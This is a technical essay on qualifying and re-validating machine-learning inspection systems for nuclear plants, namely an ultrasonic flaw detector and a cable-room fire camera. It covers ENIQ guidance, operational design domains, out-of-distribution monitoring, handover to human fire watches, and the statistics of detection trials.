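Inspectors of nuclear components have long had to make arguments of this kind. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) publishes a framework for qualifying inspections, which means showing that an inspection can do its job. The evidence goes into a document called the technical justification. A qualification body reviews this document and the results of any trials, and issues the certificates.

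In a conventional qualification, inspectors can often cover a wide range with a few worst-case test flaws. They then use physics to argue that easier flaws will also be detected. For example, a deep crack usually reflects more sound than a shallow one at the same angle, so a probe that detects the shallow crack should also detect the deep one.

In *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), ENIQ expects the case for a trained model to rely more on experiments and less on physical reasoning. The Oak Ridge results support that view. On the valve pipe, the network did worst on the largest crack, so good results on small cracks would not have guaranteed good results on big ones. ENIQ keeps physically difficult flaws in the trials but suggests that flaw types with few training examples may also count as worst cases. For the 4,096 cells, this means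 first testing those where the physics makes detection hard and those with little training data.

ENIQ also adds the choice of algorithm to the list of influential parameters, because different algorithms can fail in different ways. It adds the dataset too, which should cover everything the inspection has to find, contain representative examples of both flaws and sound material "to sufficient extent", and be free of bias that could harm the results. The list also includes how developers divide the data into training, test and qualification sets, and how independent those sets are. ENIQ does not ask developers to justify every parameter inside the model. Once they have frozen the model, inspectors can treat it like other software, with a version number and controlled revisions.

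The people who write and review the technical justification are left with the hard decision of what "to sufficient extent" means. ENIQ suggests a useful check, which is to train several models on different parts of the data and compare their results. If the results differ for a particular kind of weld, the data for that weld are probably insufficient. Similar results are less informative, because the same gap in the data could affect all the models.

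The 2021 machine-learning guidance is still in use. In May, ENIQ (2026) added it to the table of recommended practices in an appendix to the fifth issue of its general methodology.

### Limits for the cable-room camera

In their report on safety uses, Al Rashdan and colleagues name many conditions that could affect a camera, including lighting, distance and vibration, but give no numerical ranges, so the figures in the following table are invented. The table assumes that the developers have tested the model on staged fires in a mock-up of the cable room.

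| Condition | What the room requires | What the tests contain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 50 to 300 lux from orange lamps | Fires at 120 to 300 lux | Collect: stage fires at 50 to 120 lux |
| Distance | An aisle 12 metres long | Fires at 2 to 5 metres | Restrict: install three cameras, each covering up to 5 metres |
| Camera | One model with fixed settings | The same model and settings | No gap, but a different camera needs new tests |
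| Humidity | Up to 90 percent | 30 to 60 percent | Collect: repeat the tests in humid air |
| Radiation | The dose a camera receives before replacement | New cameras only | Collect: repeat the tests with a camera exposed to that dose |
| Steam | Possible leaks from a nearby pipe | No steam | Restrict: a person takes over if a leak sensor trips |
| Obstruction | Fires in the aisle and inside closed cabinets | Fires in the aisle only | Reject for cabinets: use another kind of sensor there |
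| Plant mode | Full power and outages | Full power only | Restrict to full power until outage tests are complete |

The distance limit depends on the size of the flame in the image. With the 90-degree camera described earlier, a flame 10 centimetres wide at a distance of $Z$ metres covers about $20/Z$ pixels after the software shrinks the frame. If tests show that the model needs at least 4 pixels, the limit is 5 metres. The plant could avoid buying extra cameras by cutting each frame into tiles instead of shrinking it, so that the flame would cover 8 pixels at 12 metres. But tiling changes the preparation software, so the plant would need to test the new version.

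Restricting the camera to full-power operation gives up more of its benefit than any other decision in the table. Plants mostly post fire watches during outages, so the camera would save few of the hours that justified buying it. The restriction is still sensible because the camera would be less safe to use during an outage, when scaffolding, equipment and people fill the room. Scaffolding can hide a fire, and a worker's orange jacket can look like one.

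The Idaho report suggests three ways to handle a change of plant mode:

- Train one model on all the modes. This avoids any switching, but the developers need footage from an outage, and US reactors usually refuel only every 18 to 24 months.
- Keep a separate model for each mode. Every model then needs its own test, and somebody has to switch models on the right day.
- Teach maintenance staff to retrain the model when conditions change. The plant would then have a new, untested version during its busiest weeks.

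For a safety function, training one model on all modes looks best, even if the plant has to wait for an outage to collect the data. A temporary camera could record the next outage while people continue the fire watch.

The table still gives a separate range for each condition, so the finished document also needs rules for combinations of conditions. If tests at 50 lux succeed only up to 3 metres, the 5-metre limit has to be lower in low light. Testing each condition separately would not reveal this.

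### Operational design domains

Car makers have the same difficulty with automated driving. They use the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions in which a system should function, such as road type, weather and time of day. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies a similar definition to any AI-based system. An ODD has two parts. The taxonomy lists the parameters and their ranges, as the table above does for the camera. The ontology describes how the parameters depend on one another. For example, a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. The rule that shortens the camera's range in dim light would belong to the ontology.

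A model's operational design domain (ODD) can be wider than the evidence for the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. Its ODD excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones, which may appear in too few training images for the model to learn them. The model may also fail on signs with plenty of training examples because the developers chose poor training settings. Stating that the detector works "on European roads" does not reveal either weakness. Bounding conditions based on evidence would exclude the rare signs until the developers had tested the model on them.

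### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts usually write the ODD early in a project. They can often set sensible ranges for individual parameters, but specifying how the parameters depend on one another is much harder, especially when weather is involved. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose deriving the whole domain from recorded data instead.

Their method treats each recorded condition as a point, with one coordinate for each parameter. For the camera, a point might combine a light level, a distance and a humidity. The software removes duplicates and places a bell-shaped function on every remaining point. For a new condition $x$, the function around recorded point $i$ is

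$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(x_k-x_{ik})^2}{h_{ik}^2}\right)$$

where $k$ runs over the parameters and $h_{ik}$ is the width of the bell in each direction. The value is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The software sets the widths from the gaps between neighbouring points, so that bells in well-covered regions are wide enough to join up and isolated points have little influence. It then combines the bells into one score:

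$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

A condition scores 0.61 if it is one width away from a single recorded point and 0.85 if it is one width away from two. A dim, distant fire would score close to zero if the data contained only dim, nearby fires and bright, distant ones. The method can therefore detect unfamiliar combinations that would be missed by checking each variable's range separately.

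A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers hold back some valid records, score them and choose a value that should exclude no more than a stated share of similar future records, in their case 10 percent.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. They had 622,110 recorded states for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. Each state is a combination of values describing the situation in the air. The true domain was already known, so they could compare it with the derived domain at a million test points. Half of the points were spread evenly over a region slightly larger than the permitted ranges, and the rest lay near recorded states.

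More than 99 percent of the points that the method accepted belonged to the domain. If it had accepted every point, the figure would have been 78.9 percent for the vertical part and 73.8 percent for the horizontal part. But at the chosen threshold, the method accepted only 59.2 percent of the valid vertical points and 46.1 percent of the valid horizontal ones, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the true domain. The 10 percent limit applies to future conditions that resemble the recorded ones, so it doesn't prevent the method from rejecting half of a wider domain.

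For a safety function, it is better to exclude too many conditions than too few, but a plant would have to use people in all the conditions that the method wrongly excluded. The derived region could also be unreliable, because the camera has eight conditions and few staged fires. In a synthetic test with five parameters and sparse data, Christensen and colleagues measured the overlap between the derived region and the true one as the volume they shared divided by the volume the two covered together. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the overlap was at most 2.9 percent with the default rule for the bell widths, and up to 59.1 percent with narrower bells. Setting the threshold from held-back records kept the share of wrongly excluded records on target, but the shape of the region still depended heavily on the widths.

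Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that the method finds where data are dense, and the system may not be safe there. If a plant recorded six weeks of footage through a dirty lens, the derived domain would include dirty lenses, even if the model missed every fire filmed through one. The researchers also took their test points from the same sources as the recorded data, and they have not tested the method when conditions change between development and use, as happens when a model is reused in another setting.

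The method would therefore be more useful for finding gaps than for setting limits. Engineers could build the score from the conditions in which the model has passed its tests, then calculate it for conditions measured in the cable room over several months. A low score would identify a combination of conditions for which they need to collect data or restrict the model's use. They would still have to decide which combinations the model needs to handle.

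### Checking the limits during use

Written limits protect people only if someone notices when conditions go outside them. The simplest way to detect this is to measure the conditions directly. A light sensor can raise an alert when the room gets too dim, and a humidity sensor when the air gets too damp. The alert limit should allow for sensor error. If the tests go down to 50 lux and the sensor can be wrong by 10 percent, a true level of 50 lux could read as 55 lux, so the alert should sound at a reading of 55 lux.

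Software can also check the equipment at start-up by comparing the camera model, lens settings and version numbers with the permitted list. For the flaw detector, it can check the probe angle, frequency, gain and cropping, which would have caught several of the changes that made the Oak Ridge network fail. These checks need correct inputs. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that reports temperature in Celsius to a system that expects Fahrenheit, which would read a room at 30 degrees Celsius as just below freezing.

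A frozen video stream is especially dangerous, because the model can keep classifying the same picture of a quiet aisle as "no fire" for hours. Al Rashdan and colleagues recommend periodic checks for frozen frames and a watchdog timer, a device or program that reacts when the software stops responding in time. The watchdog alone may not catch a frozen picture, because the software is still running normally. The plant could also check that each frame has a new timestamp and that successive frames differ slightly, since camera noise changes the picture even in a still room.

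Obstruction is harder to measure. One option is to put small markers along the aisle and raise an alert when any marker is blocked from the camera's view. This would detect scaffolding in front of a marker but not a toolbox between two markers. For plant mode, staff can check the work schedule and switch to a human fire watch before the scaffolding goes up.

Some conditions are impossible to check at the time of use. A limit on grain size would make physical sense for the flaw detector, but PNNL found no reliable way to measure the grain structure of an installed cast pipe from outside. The inspection company would do better to exclude cast steel altogether, because it can check a pipe's material in the plant's records.

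### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No set of sensors can check for everything that might appear in front of a camera. For example, somebody may hang an orange tarpaulin in the aisle while the light, humidity and plant mode all remain within their limits. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike those used to build or test the model. Christensen and colleagues suggest using their score as such a detector while a system is running. A falling score could trigger a warning and, if it kept falling, a handover to a person.

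They measured how well the score identifies unfamiliar conditions by removing a region from the vertical collision-avoidance data and then testing points from that region. The method wrongly accepted 4.2 percent of them. A convex hull around the remaining data, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points, wrongly accepted 54.7 percent because it enclosed much of the missing region. When the researchers gave their method examples from the region, marked as outside the domain, its error fell to 0.55 percent. The 4.2 percent figure is the better guide to how the method would handle unforeseen conditions in a plant, because no examples of those conditions would be available in advance.

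The monitor also flags some familiar conditions. With the 10 percent setting, up to one in ten would score below the threshold. A plant that calculated the score once a minute could get about 144 needless alerts a day, and staff would soon ignore them. Lowering the threshold would reduce needless alerts, but the monitor would miss more unfamiliar conditions. Requiring several low scores in a row would remove brief alerts but delay the response to a real change.

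Christensen and colleagues tested the method only on measured quantities, not on images. A monitor for the tarpaulin would have to work on the image itself, for example by comparing the features that a neural network calculates from it with those from the test images. Christensen and colleagues left out neural detectors because a trained monitor would need its own safety evidence, including its own operating conditions. That objection is reasonable, but leaving them out means the plant has no monitor for changes that show up only in the image. A trained monitor may therefore still be worth having as an extra warning, provided that the safety case does not depend on it.

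In fire detection, a real fire is also an unusual input. If the developers build the monitor from footage of normal conditions, and the plant's software ignores the model whenever the monitor flags a frame, a fire would cause the software to ignore the fire detector. An alert from the monitor should therefore never cancel a fire alarm. It should prompt someone to check, whatever the model's output.

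Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some failures. It would not flag a welding arc in the cable room, because the arc looks just like one in the workshop, although it should now trigger an alarm. It would also accept a familiar kind of fire that the model had failed to learn.

### Watching the false-call rate

A plant can also monitor the model's answers. ENIQ advises inspectors to watch the false-call rate closely because a rise may be an early sign that the new data differ from the training data. Most inspected material is sound, so the model has far more chances to make a false call than to miss a flaw. If its performance gets worse, extra false calls should therefore appear first.

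Suppose a flaw detector examines 10,000 images of sound metal a week and wrongly flags 1 percent of them. Inspectors would expect about 100 false calls a week, usually between 80 and 120 if the errors are independent. A jump to 200 would be obvious within a week. The same week might include no cracked welds, so there would be no misses to count. Neighbouring images often cause false calls together, so inspectors should count separate places on the weld rather than individual images, and allow for more variation.

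The warning works only if the change makes sound metal look more like a flaw. To see what happens otherwise, suppose the model's scores average 0 for images of sound metal and 4 for images of flawed metal, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 for each group. The model reports a flaw when the score exceeds 2.33.

| Change in the new setting | False calls per 10,000 sound images | Flaws missed |
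|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 5% |
| Sound images score 1 point higher | 920 | 5% |
| Flawed images score 2 points lower | 100 | 63% |
| All images score 1 point lower | 4 | 25% |

When grain noise raises the scores of images without flaws, false calls increase ninefold, which warns the inspectors. When cracks return weaker echoes but the background stays the same, the model misses most of the flaws and the false-call rate doesn't change. If somebody sets the gain too low, every score drops and the miss rate rises fivefold, but the detector would seem to have improved because false calls almost disappear.

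The Oak Ridge results suggest that these silent failures are common. In 13 of the transfers listed earlier, the network detected fewer than half of the flaw images. In 10 of those 13, it wrongly flagged no more than 2 percent of the sound images, so an inspector watching for a surge of false calls would probably have noticed nothing. The 13 transfers share a handful of specimens, so the proportion could be quite different elsewhere, but they show that a low false-call rate is no evidence that a detector still works. ENIQ's more limited claim, that the rate can serve as an early warning, is still fair.

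Inspectors can improve the warning by investigating unusually low false-call rates as well as high ones. This would catch the gain error in the table but not the weaker crack echoes. To detect a rise in misses, they have to test the model on known flaws. For example, the inspection company could scan a reference specimen containing such flaws at the start of each shift, using the same probe and settings. That would reveal a fault in the equipment or software, but not a difference between the specimen's metal and the plant's.

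Fire cameras are harder to check in this way because a plant would not want to light fires beside safety cables every week. Al Rashdan and colleagues suggest showing the camera a video of a fire, but they warn that filming a screen may reduce the image quality and affect the test. They also suggest feeding recorded video directly into the model. This would not test the lens, the camera or the light in the room, so the plant would have to check those separately and show that the partial tests together can replace a full one.

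### Handing the task back to people

When conditions exceed the limits, a person has to take over. Al Rashdan and colleagues regard this as a normal part of the design, both for failures and for maintenance. The system should notify the operators when it can't do its job and fail in a known state that does not confuse them. A display that still shows "no fire" after the camera has failed would confuse them, whereas "Camera unavailable, fire watch required" would be much clearer. The same applies if a supporting system such as the power supply or the network fails, because the camera then cannot work even if the model is intact.

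The handover has to be fast enough for the job. Suppose the fire watch requires an inspection every 15 minutes. The monitor takes 3 minutes to confirm that the room is too dim, the control room takes 2 minutes to respond, and a trained person needs 8 minutes to get there. The total is 13 minutes, which leaves a 2-minute margin. Al Rashdan and colleagues also want the plant to establish the longest the system can take to reach a decision, so that operators know when to stop waiting for it.

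A single event can disable many cameras at once. If an outage puts 20 rooms outside their limits and each inspection takes 3 minutes including the walk, one person would need an hour to inspect them all, and inspecting every room every 15 minutes would take four people. The plant must keep those people available and trained, which reduces the savings from the cameras. It can plan for an outage months ahead, but a network failure at night can happen without warning.

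For ultrasonic inspection, the handover depends on how much of the data people already examine. In one of several arrangements that ENIQ describes, analysts study the complete scan and the model only draws their attention to suspicious areas, so they can carry on without it. In another, they study only the areas that the model flags. If the model then turns out to have worked outside its limits, nobody has examined the rest of the scan, and an analyst has to go through all of it. Under Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE*, which covers non-destructive evaluation in shipping and other industries, qualified people and organisations remain responsible for the results even when they use AI, and they can hardly exercise that responsibility over parts of a scan that nobody has seen.

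Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what to do immediately after each alert, how to assess its effects and how to correct its cause. The assessment has to cover past results as well as future ones. If inspectors find on Friday that somebody changed the gain on Tuesday, they need to reanalyse every scan since the last successful check, and repeat the scans if the stored signals are too poor. A plant can't repeat its past monitoring for fires, so its cameras need more frequent checks.

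Before a camera returns to service, staff should confirm that conditions in the room are back within limits. They can also give the model a stored test image and compare its output with the expected result, a check that Al Rashdan and colleagues suggest after maintenance. If somebody has changed the lens, the software or the model, a single image is not enough, and the person on watch stays until the new version has passed its tests.

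## Testing the model again in the new setting

Re-validation means testing the exact model, equipment and procedure that the plant will use, on cases from the target setting, against criteria written down beforehand. If engineers choose the pass mark after seeing the results, or adjust the alarm threshold on the test cases, the test result will probably be better than the model's later performance.

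### Writing the claim first

A claim like "the camera detects fires reliably" is too vague to test. A testable version for the cable room might be that, within its bounding conditions, the system raises an alarm within 60 seconds of a flame 10 centimetres wide becoming visible, misses fewer than 1 percent of such fires, and gives no more than one false alarm per camera per week. The figures are invented, but each one defines in advance what counts as a failure. Under the time limit, for example, an alarm after five minutes counts as a miss.

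Overall accuracy is a poor criterion because it can hide a failure to find flaws, as with the dissimilar-metal welds. When Elen and colleagues tested the thick-plate network on images of the valve pipe, it labelled every image "non-flaw" and still scored 73 percent. If only one image in 1,000 had shown a flaw, it would have scored 99.9 percent. The criteria should therefore limit the miss rate and the false-call rate separately.

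Each limit needs its own test material. Prosser (2023), reviewing a 1970s study of NASA's inspection methods, points out that it included no uncracked specimens, so nobody could estimate false calls from it. An inspector who marked every specimen as cracked would have got a perfect score. For the fire camera, the plant can easily collect footage without fires by recording the real room. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate $\lambda$ per week, the chance of none in $T$ weeks is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which is about 5 percent when $\lambda = 3/T$. Three weeks without a false alarm would just support the limit of one per week, but only for the conditions that occurred in those weeks.

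ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) also calls for the plan to include the evaluation rules before the trials begin. It allows rules ranging from a statistical calculation to a judgement by the qualification body. A numerical rule seems safer for a trained model, because the experts have less physics on which to base a judgement.

### Setting the alarm threshold on separate cases

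The alarm threshold is part of the frozen version, so developers have to set it before the final test. They need labelled target cases to set it, and they can't reuse those cases in that test.

Suppose the developers set aside 20 cracked specimens and put the threshold just below the lowest score among them. The model finds all 20, but only because the developers chose the threshold to include them. The next crack of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 21, so it has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring below all the others. The expected miss rate is therefore 4.8 percent. Reducing it to 1 percent by this method would take 99 cracked specimens.

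A lower threshold finds smaller flaws but produces more false calls. The US Department of Defense's handbook on inspection reliability, *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), plots both effects against the threshold so that engineers can see the trade-off at each setting. Engineers should choose the threshold before the final test. If they move it afterwards to reduce false calls, they have created a new version, and the old test cases have become its tuning data.

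### Counting fires instead of frames

Suppose the plant stages 30 fires, records 100 frames of each, and the model classifies all 3,000 frames correctly. If every frame were an independent test, the result would support a miss rate below 0.1 percent. But frames of the same fire share the same fuel, position and light. A standard correction gives the effective number of cases as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

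where $n$ is the number of frames, $k$ the number of frames per fire and $\rho$ the correlation between results for frames of the same fire. With $\rho = 0.9$, the 3,000 frames are worth about 33 independent ones. It is simpler to count the 30 fires, which support a miss rate below about 10 percent.

Sharing specimens between training and testing causes a similar problem. The Oak Ridge network trained on the large pipe's cracks did well only on that pipe. Each specimen and each recording session should therefore go entirely into either training or testing. New recordings from the target setting also avoid most of the overlap between public datasets that Al Rashdan and colleagues warn about.

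### How many successes a claim needs

Let $p$ be the highest miss rate that the plant will accept. If the model's true miss rate were exactly $p$, the chance that it would find all of $n$ independent flaws is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the miss rate is below $p$, the tester needs enough flaws to make such a lucky run improbable:

$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

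$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For 95 percent confidence and a 10 percent miss rate, this is 28.4, so the test needs 29 flaws. If the plan allows one miss, the chance of finding exactly $n-1$ flaws has to go into the sum too:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 1-C$$

| Claim at 95% confidence | Flaws needed, no misses | Flaws needed, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
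| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Aerospace companies use the first row to qualify inspectors. According to *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*, from the standards organisation ASTM, an inspector who finds 29 out of 29 cracks passes. An inspector who misses one may be tested on 17 more, and passes by finding all of them, for a total of 45 out of 46. ASTM stresses that the cracks must be independent and of the same type and size, since otherwise there is no single detection rate to estimate.

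The second chance weakens the guarantee a little. An inspector with a true miss rate of 10 percent has a 4.7 percent chance of passing at once and a further 2.5 percent chance of passing after one miss. The total is 7.2 percent, so the full procedure gives about 93 percent confidence rather than 95. Repeated attempts with a model weaken it more. If a company submits five versions, each with the same true miss rate of 10 percent, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one finds all 29 flaws is about 21 percent. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require new flaws for each.

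Good detectors also fail these tests quite often. If the limit is a 10 percent miss rate, a detector with a true miss rate of 5 percent has only a 23 percent chance of finding 29 flaws out of 29. A model has a reasonable chance of passing only if it is much better than the claim requires, or if the test includes more flaws and allows some misses. TrueFlaw's April model missed three flaws in about 40. A test with three misses needs 76 flaws to support a claim of 90 percent detection, so this result would not have supported that claim, although the model may well be that good.

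Collecting cases naturally is impractical for rare events. If one weld in 500 has a crack, an inspection company would have to examine about 150,000 welds to find 299 cracked ones, and would need another reliable method to identify them. For the cable room, somebody has to stage the fires in a mock-up. At four fires a day, 299 take about 15 working weeks and 2,995 take about three years. Making half the test cases fires doesn't distort the miss rate, which depends only on the fires. But the share of alarms that are genuine still has to be calculated using the plant's own fire frequency.

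Some programmes can't find even 29 flaws to test on. Forsyth, Suits and colleagues wrote guidance for NASA on demonstrations with fewer. A perfect score on ten flaws shows only that the miss rate is below 26 percent. A stronger claim needs other evidence, such as earlier tests on similar parts.

### When each group needs its own claim

A result pooled from several groups may not describe any of them. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* illustrates this with inspection data from four engine disks. Analysts who wrongly combine the data get an "average" detection curve that fits none of the disks. From that curve, they get a reliably detected crack size of 132 thousandths of an inch (3.4 millimetres). Anyone relying on that figure would be too confident about some disks and too cautious about others.

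Suppose the cable-room camera has to detect five kinds of fire, and the plant stages 60 of each. If the model finds all 300, the plant can say with 95 percent confidence that the pooled miss rate is below 1 percent, but only that the rate for each kind is below about 5 percent. To show a rate below 1 percent for every kind, the plant would have to stage 299 fires of each, or 1,495 in total, and the model would have to find them all.

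The plant may also need a stricter confidence level, depending on how it will use the results. If it will install the camera only when all five groups pass, 95 percent confidence in each is enough, because a model that is too weak in one group has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that group's test. If it will use the camera for whichever groups pass, a model that falls just short of the requirement in every group would pass at least one of the five tests about 23 percent of the time. Raising the confidence to 99 percent in each group reduces that to about 5 percent, but requires 459 fires per group.

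Engineers should choose how to group the test cases before the test, using conditions they expect to matter, such as distance, lighting and type of fuel. If they later find a group on which the model performs poorly, they should restrict the model's use or collect more cases. Good performance on a group found afterwards is much weaker evidence, because some group will look good by chance if the data are divided in enough ways.

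### Comparing the new setting with the old

A plant may also want to know how much worse the model performs in the new setting. It is a common mistake to conclude that performance has carried over because the miss rates in the old and new settings don't differ significantly. Small tests rarely find a significant difference, so the less a plant tests, the more likely it is to reach this conclusion.

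A better rule puts the burden of proof on the claim that little has changed. Before the test, the plant sets a tolerated loss $\delta$, the largest increase in the miss rate that it could accept. If $m_S$ and $m_T$ are the observed miss rates on $n_S$ source cases and $n_T$ target cases, an approximate 95 percent upper limit on the increase is

$$U = (m_T - m_S) + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{m_S(1-m_S)}{n_S}+\frac{m_T(1-m_T)}{n_T}}$$

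and the model passes only if $U < \delta$.

Idaho's model missed 69 of about 1,237 fire images, or 5.6 percent. Suppose it misses 14 of 200 staged fires in the mock-up, or 7 percent, and the tolerated increase in the miss rate is 4 percentage points. The observed increase is 1.4 points, which is far from statistically significant, but its upper confidence limit is 4.6 points, so the model fails the test. If it missed 28 of 400 fires, the miss rate would still be 7 percent, but the upper limit would be 3.8 points and the model would pass.

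The formula treats Idaho's images as independent, but many came from similar footage, so it overstates how much evidence they provide. It is also unreliable when there are few misses. NIST (2020), the US measurement institute, explains how to calculate confidence bounds on detection and false-alarm rates. A comparison can't replace an absolute limit, because a model that missed 40 percent of fires in both rooms would show no loss.

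### Detection by flaw size

A single miss rate for a mixed set of flaws depends on how many of them are small. Inspectors therefore often estimate a probability-of-detection (POD) curve, which gives the chance of finding a flaw of each size. When a trial records only hits and misses, analysts commonly fit

$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{POD}(a)}{1-\mathrm{POD}(a)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln a$$

where $a$ is the flaw size and the trial data determine $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. Suppose the fit makes the odds of detection $(a/2)^4$, with $a$ in millimetres. The model then finds half of all 2-millimetre cracks. At 3.5 millimetres the odds are 9 to 1, so it finds 90 percent, and engineers write this size as $a_{90}$.

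Another set of specimens would have given a slightly different curve, so analysts also draw a 95 percent confidence bound below it. The bound might not reach 90 percent until 4.5 millimetres, and that larger size is $a_{90/95}$. The safety case should use this figure. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* points out that inspectors may still reliably find only about nine in ten flaws of that size. It would be dangerous for a stress engineer to treat it as the largest crack that inspectors could miss.

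If the equipment records the strength of each echo, analysts can instead model how strength grows with flaw size and calculate the chance that it exceeds the threshold. The technical pages of AFGROW, a crack-growth program, call this the better analysis when such data exist. However, a neural network rarely works from a single echo strength, and ENIQ says that a detection threshold therefore doesn't carry over to it straightforwardly. ENIQ suggests measures such as the ROC curve, which plots detections against false calls as the threshold varies, but *MIL-HDBK-1823A* warns that an ROC curve takes no account of flaw size.

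Developers could plot the network's score against flaw size, but they should inspect the points before fitting a curve. The usual probability-of-detection (POD) curve rises steadily with flaw size, so it would have hidden the Oak Ridge network's poor result on the largest crack in the valve pipe. A POD curve for a trained model is therefore convincing only within a group of similar flaws where the data show detection improving with size.

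### ENIQ's practical trials

European nuclear inspectors seldom have 299 cracked pipes to test on. According to ENIQ's general methodology, a purely statistical demonstration is often impractical, so inspectors combine a modest number of trials with the technical justification. How much of each they need depends partly on the consequences of failure. Under ENIQ's *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025), the plant operator sets the level of assurance and the qualification body decides what evidence would provide it.

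The difficulty of the inspection also matters, and ENIQ's example matches the flaw detector's move. A simple weld in ferritic steel, the family that includes ordinary carbon steel, can often qualify on the technical justification alone, while a complicated weld in austenitic stainless steel needs more extensive work at the same level. The detector may therefore never have had a practical trial in its original setting. For the highest level, ENIQ expects test pieces that reproduce the component's shape, and its metal structure where that matters, and contain flaws that are as realistic as possible. For lower levels, flat plates with machined notches may be enough.

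Trials can be open, meaning that the inspectors know where the flaws are, or blind. The general methodology favours open trials for equipment and procedures, because the inspectors then have to explain every result to the qualification body. Blind trials suit testing people. For systems that use machine learning, ENIQ recommends a single blind trial that covers equipment, procedures and people. This makes sense, since a network can't give the explanations that make an open trial useful, and developers who knew the flaws could tune the model to them. But a combined trial makes failures harder to diagnose, because a missed crack may be the fault of the probe, the model or the analyst. Testers can narrow down the cause by keeping the raw signals and having an expert check afterwards whether they contain the crack's echo.

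The qualification body designs and controls a separate qualification dataset, which developers can't use for training or tuning. For blind trials in general, ENIQ wants staff to conceal the marks on test pieces, lock away the drawings, supervise throughout and make sure that no data leave the site. Inspectors may practise only on test pieces that won't appear in the blind trial. Keeping the data on site also protects the next trial, because a company that took the scans home could train the next version of its model on the same specimens that version may be tested on.

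The trial flaws include worst cases, which are physically hard to detect, and sometimes flaws smaller than the target size. The model doesn't have to find the smaller ones, but the results give an idea of its margin. ENIQ gives 100 percent detection as an example of a pass mark for flaws at or above the target size.

A perfect score on 12 flaws is compatible with a true miss rate of 22 percent, and the physical reasoning that extends such a result to easier flaws is weaker for a trained model. ENIQ acknowledges that systems using trained models may need to be tested on additional flaws but doesn't say how many, so two qualification bodies could reasonably demand very different amounts of evidence.

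### Whether qualified performance carries over

ENIQ says that human inspectors may perform differently in a trial and in a plant, whereas a trained model's performance is "expected to carry on unaltered in the actual inspection setting".

This is true of the calculation. A frozen model normally gives the same answer to the same signal at night in a hot containment building as it did in the trial. But its miss rate also depends on the signals it receives, as the Oak Ridge test without the gain adjustment showed. ENIQ's guidance says elsewhere that performance is expected to deteriorate on data poorly represented in training. Its general methodology limits a qualification to defined boundaries and has the qualification body update its file if site results deviate from those of the trial. The expectation is therefore reasonable only if the plant's signals resemble those in the trial, and a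 plant reusing a model has to show that they do.

Trained models are now used in plants. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, reports that it completed successful field trials in 2022 and 2023 of a model that examines the places where tubes pass through a reactor vessel's head. Sweden's Ringhals plant has used machine learning to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection during an outage, which *AI Takes On Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* (Materials Evaluation, 2025) describes as a first.

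Such inspections show that the software can cope with an outage, but they provide little evidence about misses if hardly any of the inspected parts are cracked. If a model examines 500 welds, two of which have cracks, and finds both, its true miss rate could still be 78 percent. Inspectors also have to know the real condition of the welds that the model passed. ENIQ notes that validating results from a plant often requires further evaluation, possibly by cutting the component up. Plants can cut up the occasional replaced pipe. For the first few outages, analysts could also read the complete scans without seeing the model's output, which would expose many of the misses that a person would have caught.

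### Artificial test cases

Engineers who don't have enough real flaws for testing can machine notches, simulate echoes or digitally insert a recorded crack into scans of undamaged metal. Elen lists tests with such digitally modified flaws among PNNL's next steps. Engineers could test the camera in a similar way by superimposing recorded flames on footage of the cable room.

Inserted flaws are good for testing how the background affects the model. If developers insert each of 40 recorded cracks into a scan from each of 25 flaw-free welds, they get 1,000 test images and can see whether grain noise from any of the welds causes the model to make errors. But the images contain only 40 different cracks, so they can't support the claims that 1,000 different cracks would. An inserted echo also keeps its shape from the original metal, whereas a real crack's echo would have travelled through the new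 weld's grains.

Simulated flaws can be too easy a test, as in Pyle's pipeline experiment, where testing on simulations alone would have greatly overstated the network's accuracy.

ENIQ has the qualification body judge whether artificial flaws give responses that are realistic or conservative, meaning at least as hard to detect as those from real flaws. For a neural network, that judgement can't be based on physics alone. An Oak Ridge network trained on cracks missed nearly all the saw-cut images from the thick plate, although saw cuts usually return stronger echoes. Artificial cases are therefore most useful early on, as an inexpensive way to decide whether to stop and investigate or to pay for real specimens.

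### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods are meant to estimate how often a model is right in the target setting from unlabelled data alone. The simplest averages the model's confidence scores. If those scores are accurate probabilities and average 97 percent, about 97 percent of the model's answers should be right. But domain shift can make the scores inaccurate, and a model can be very confident about echoes unlike any in its training data.

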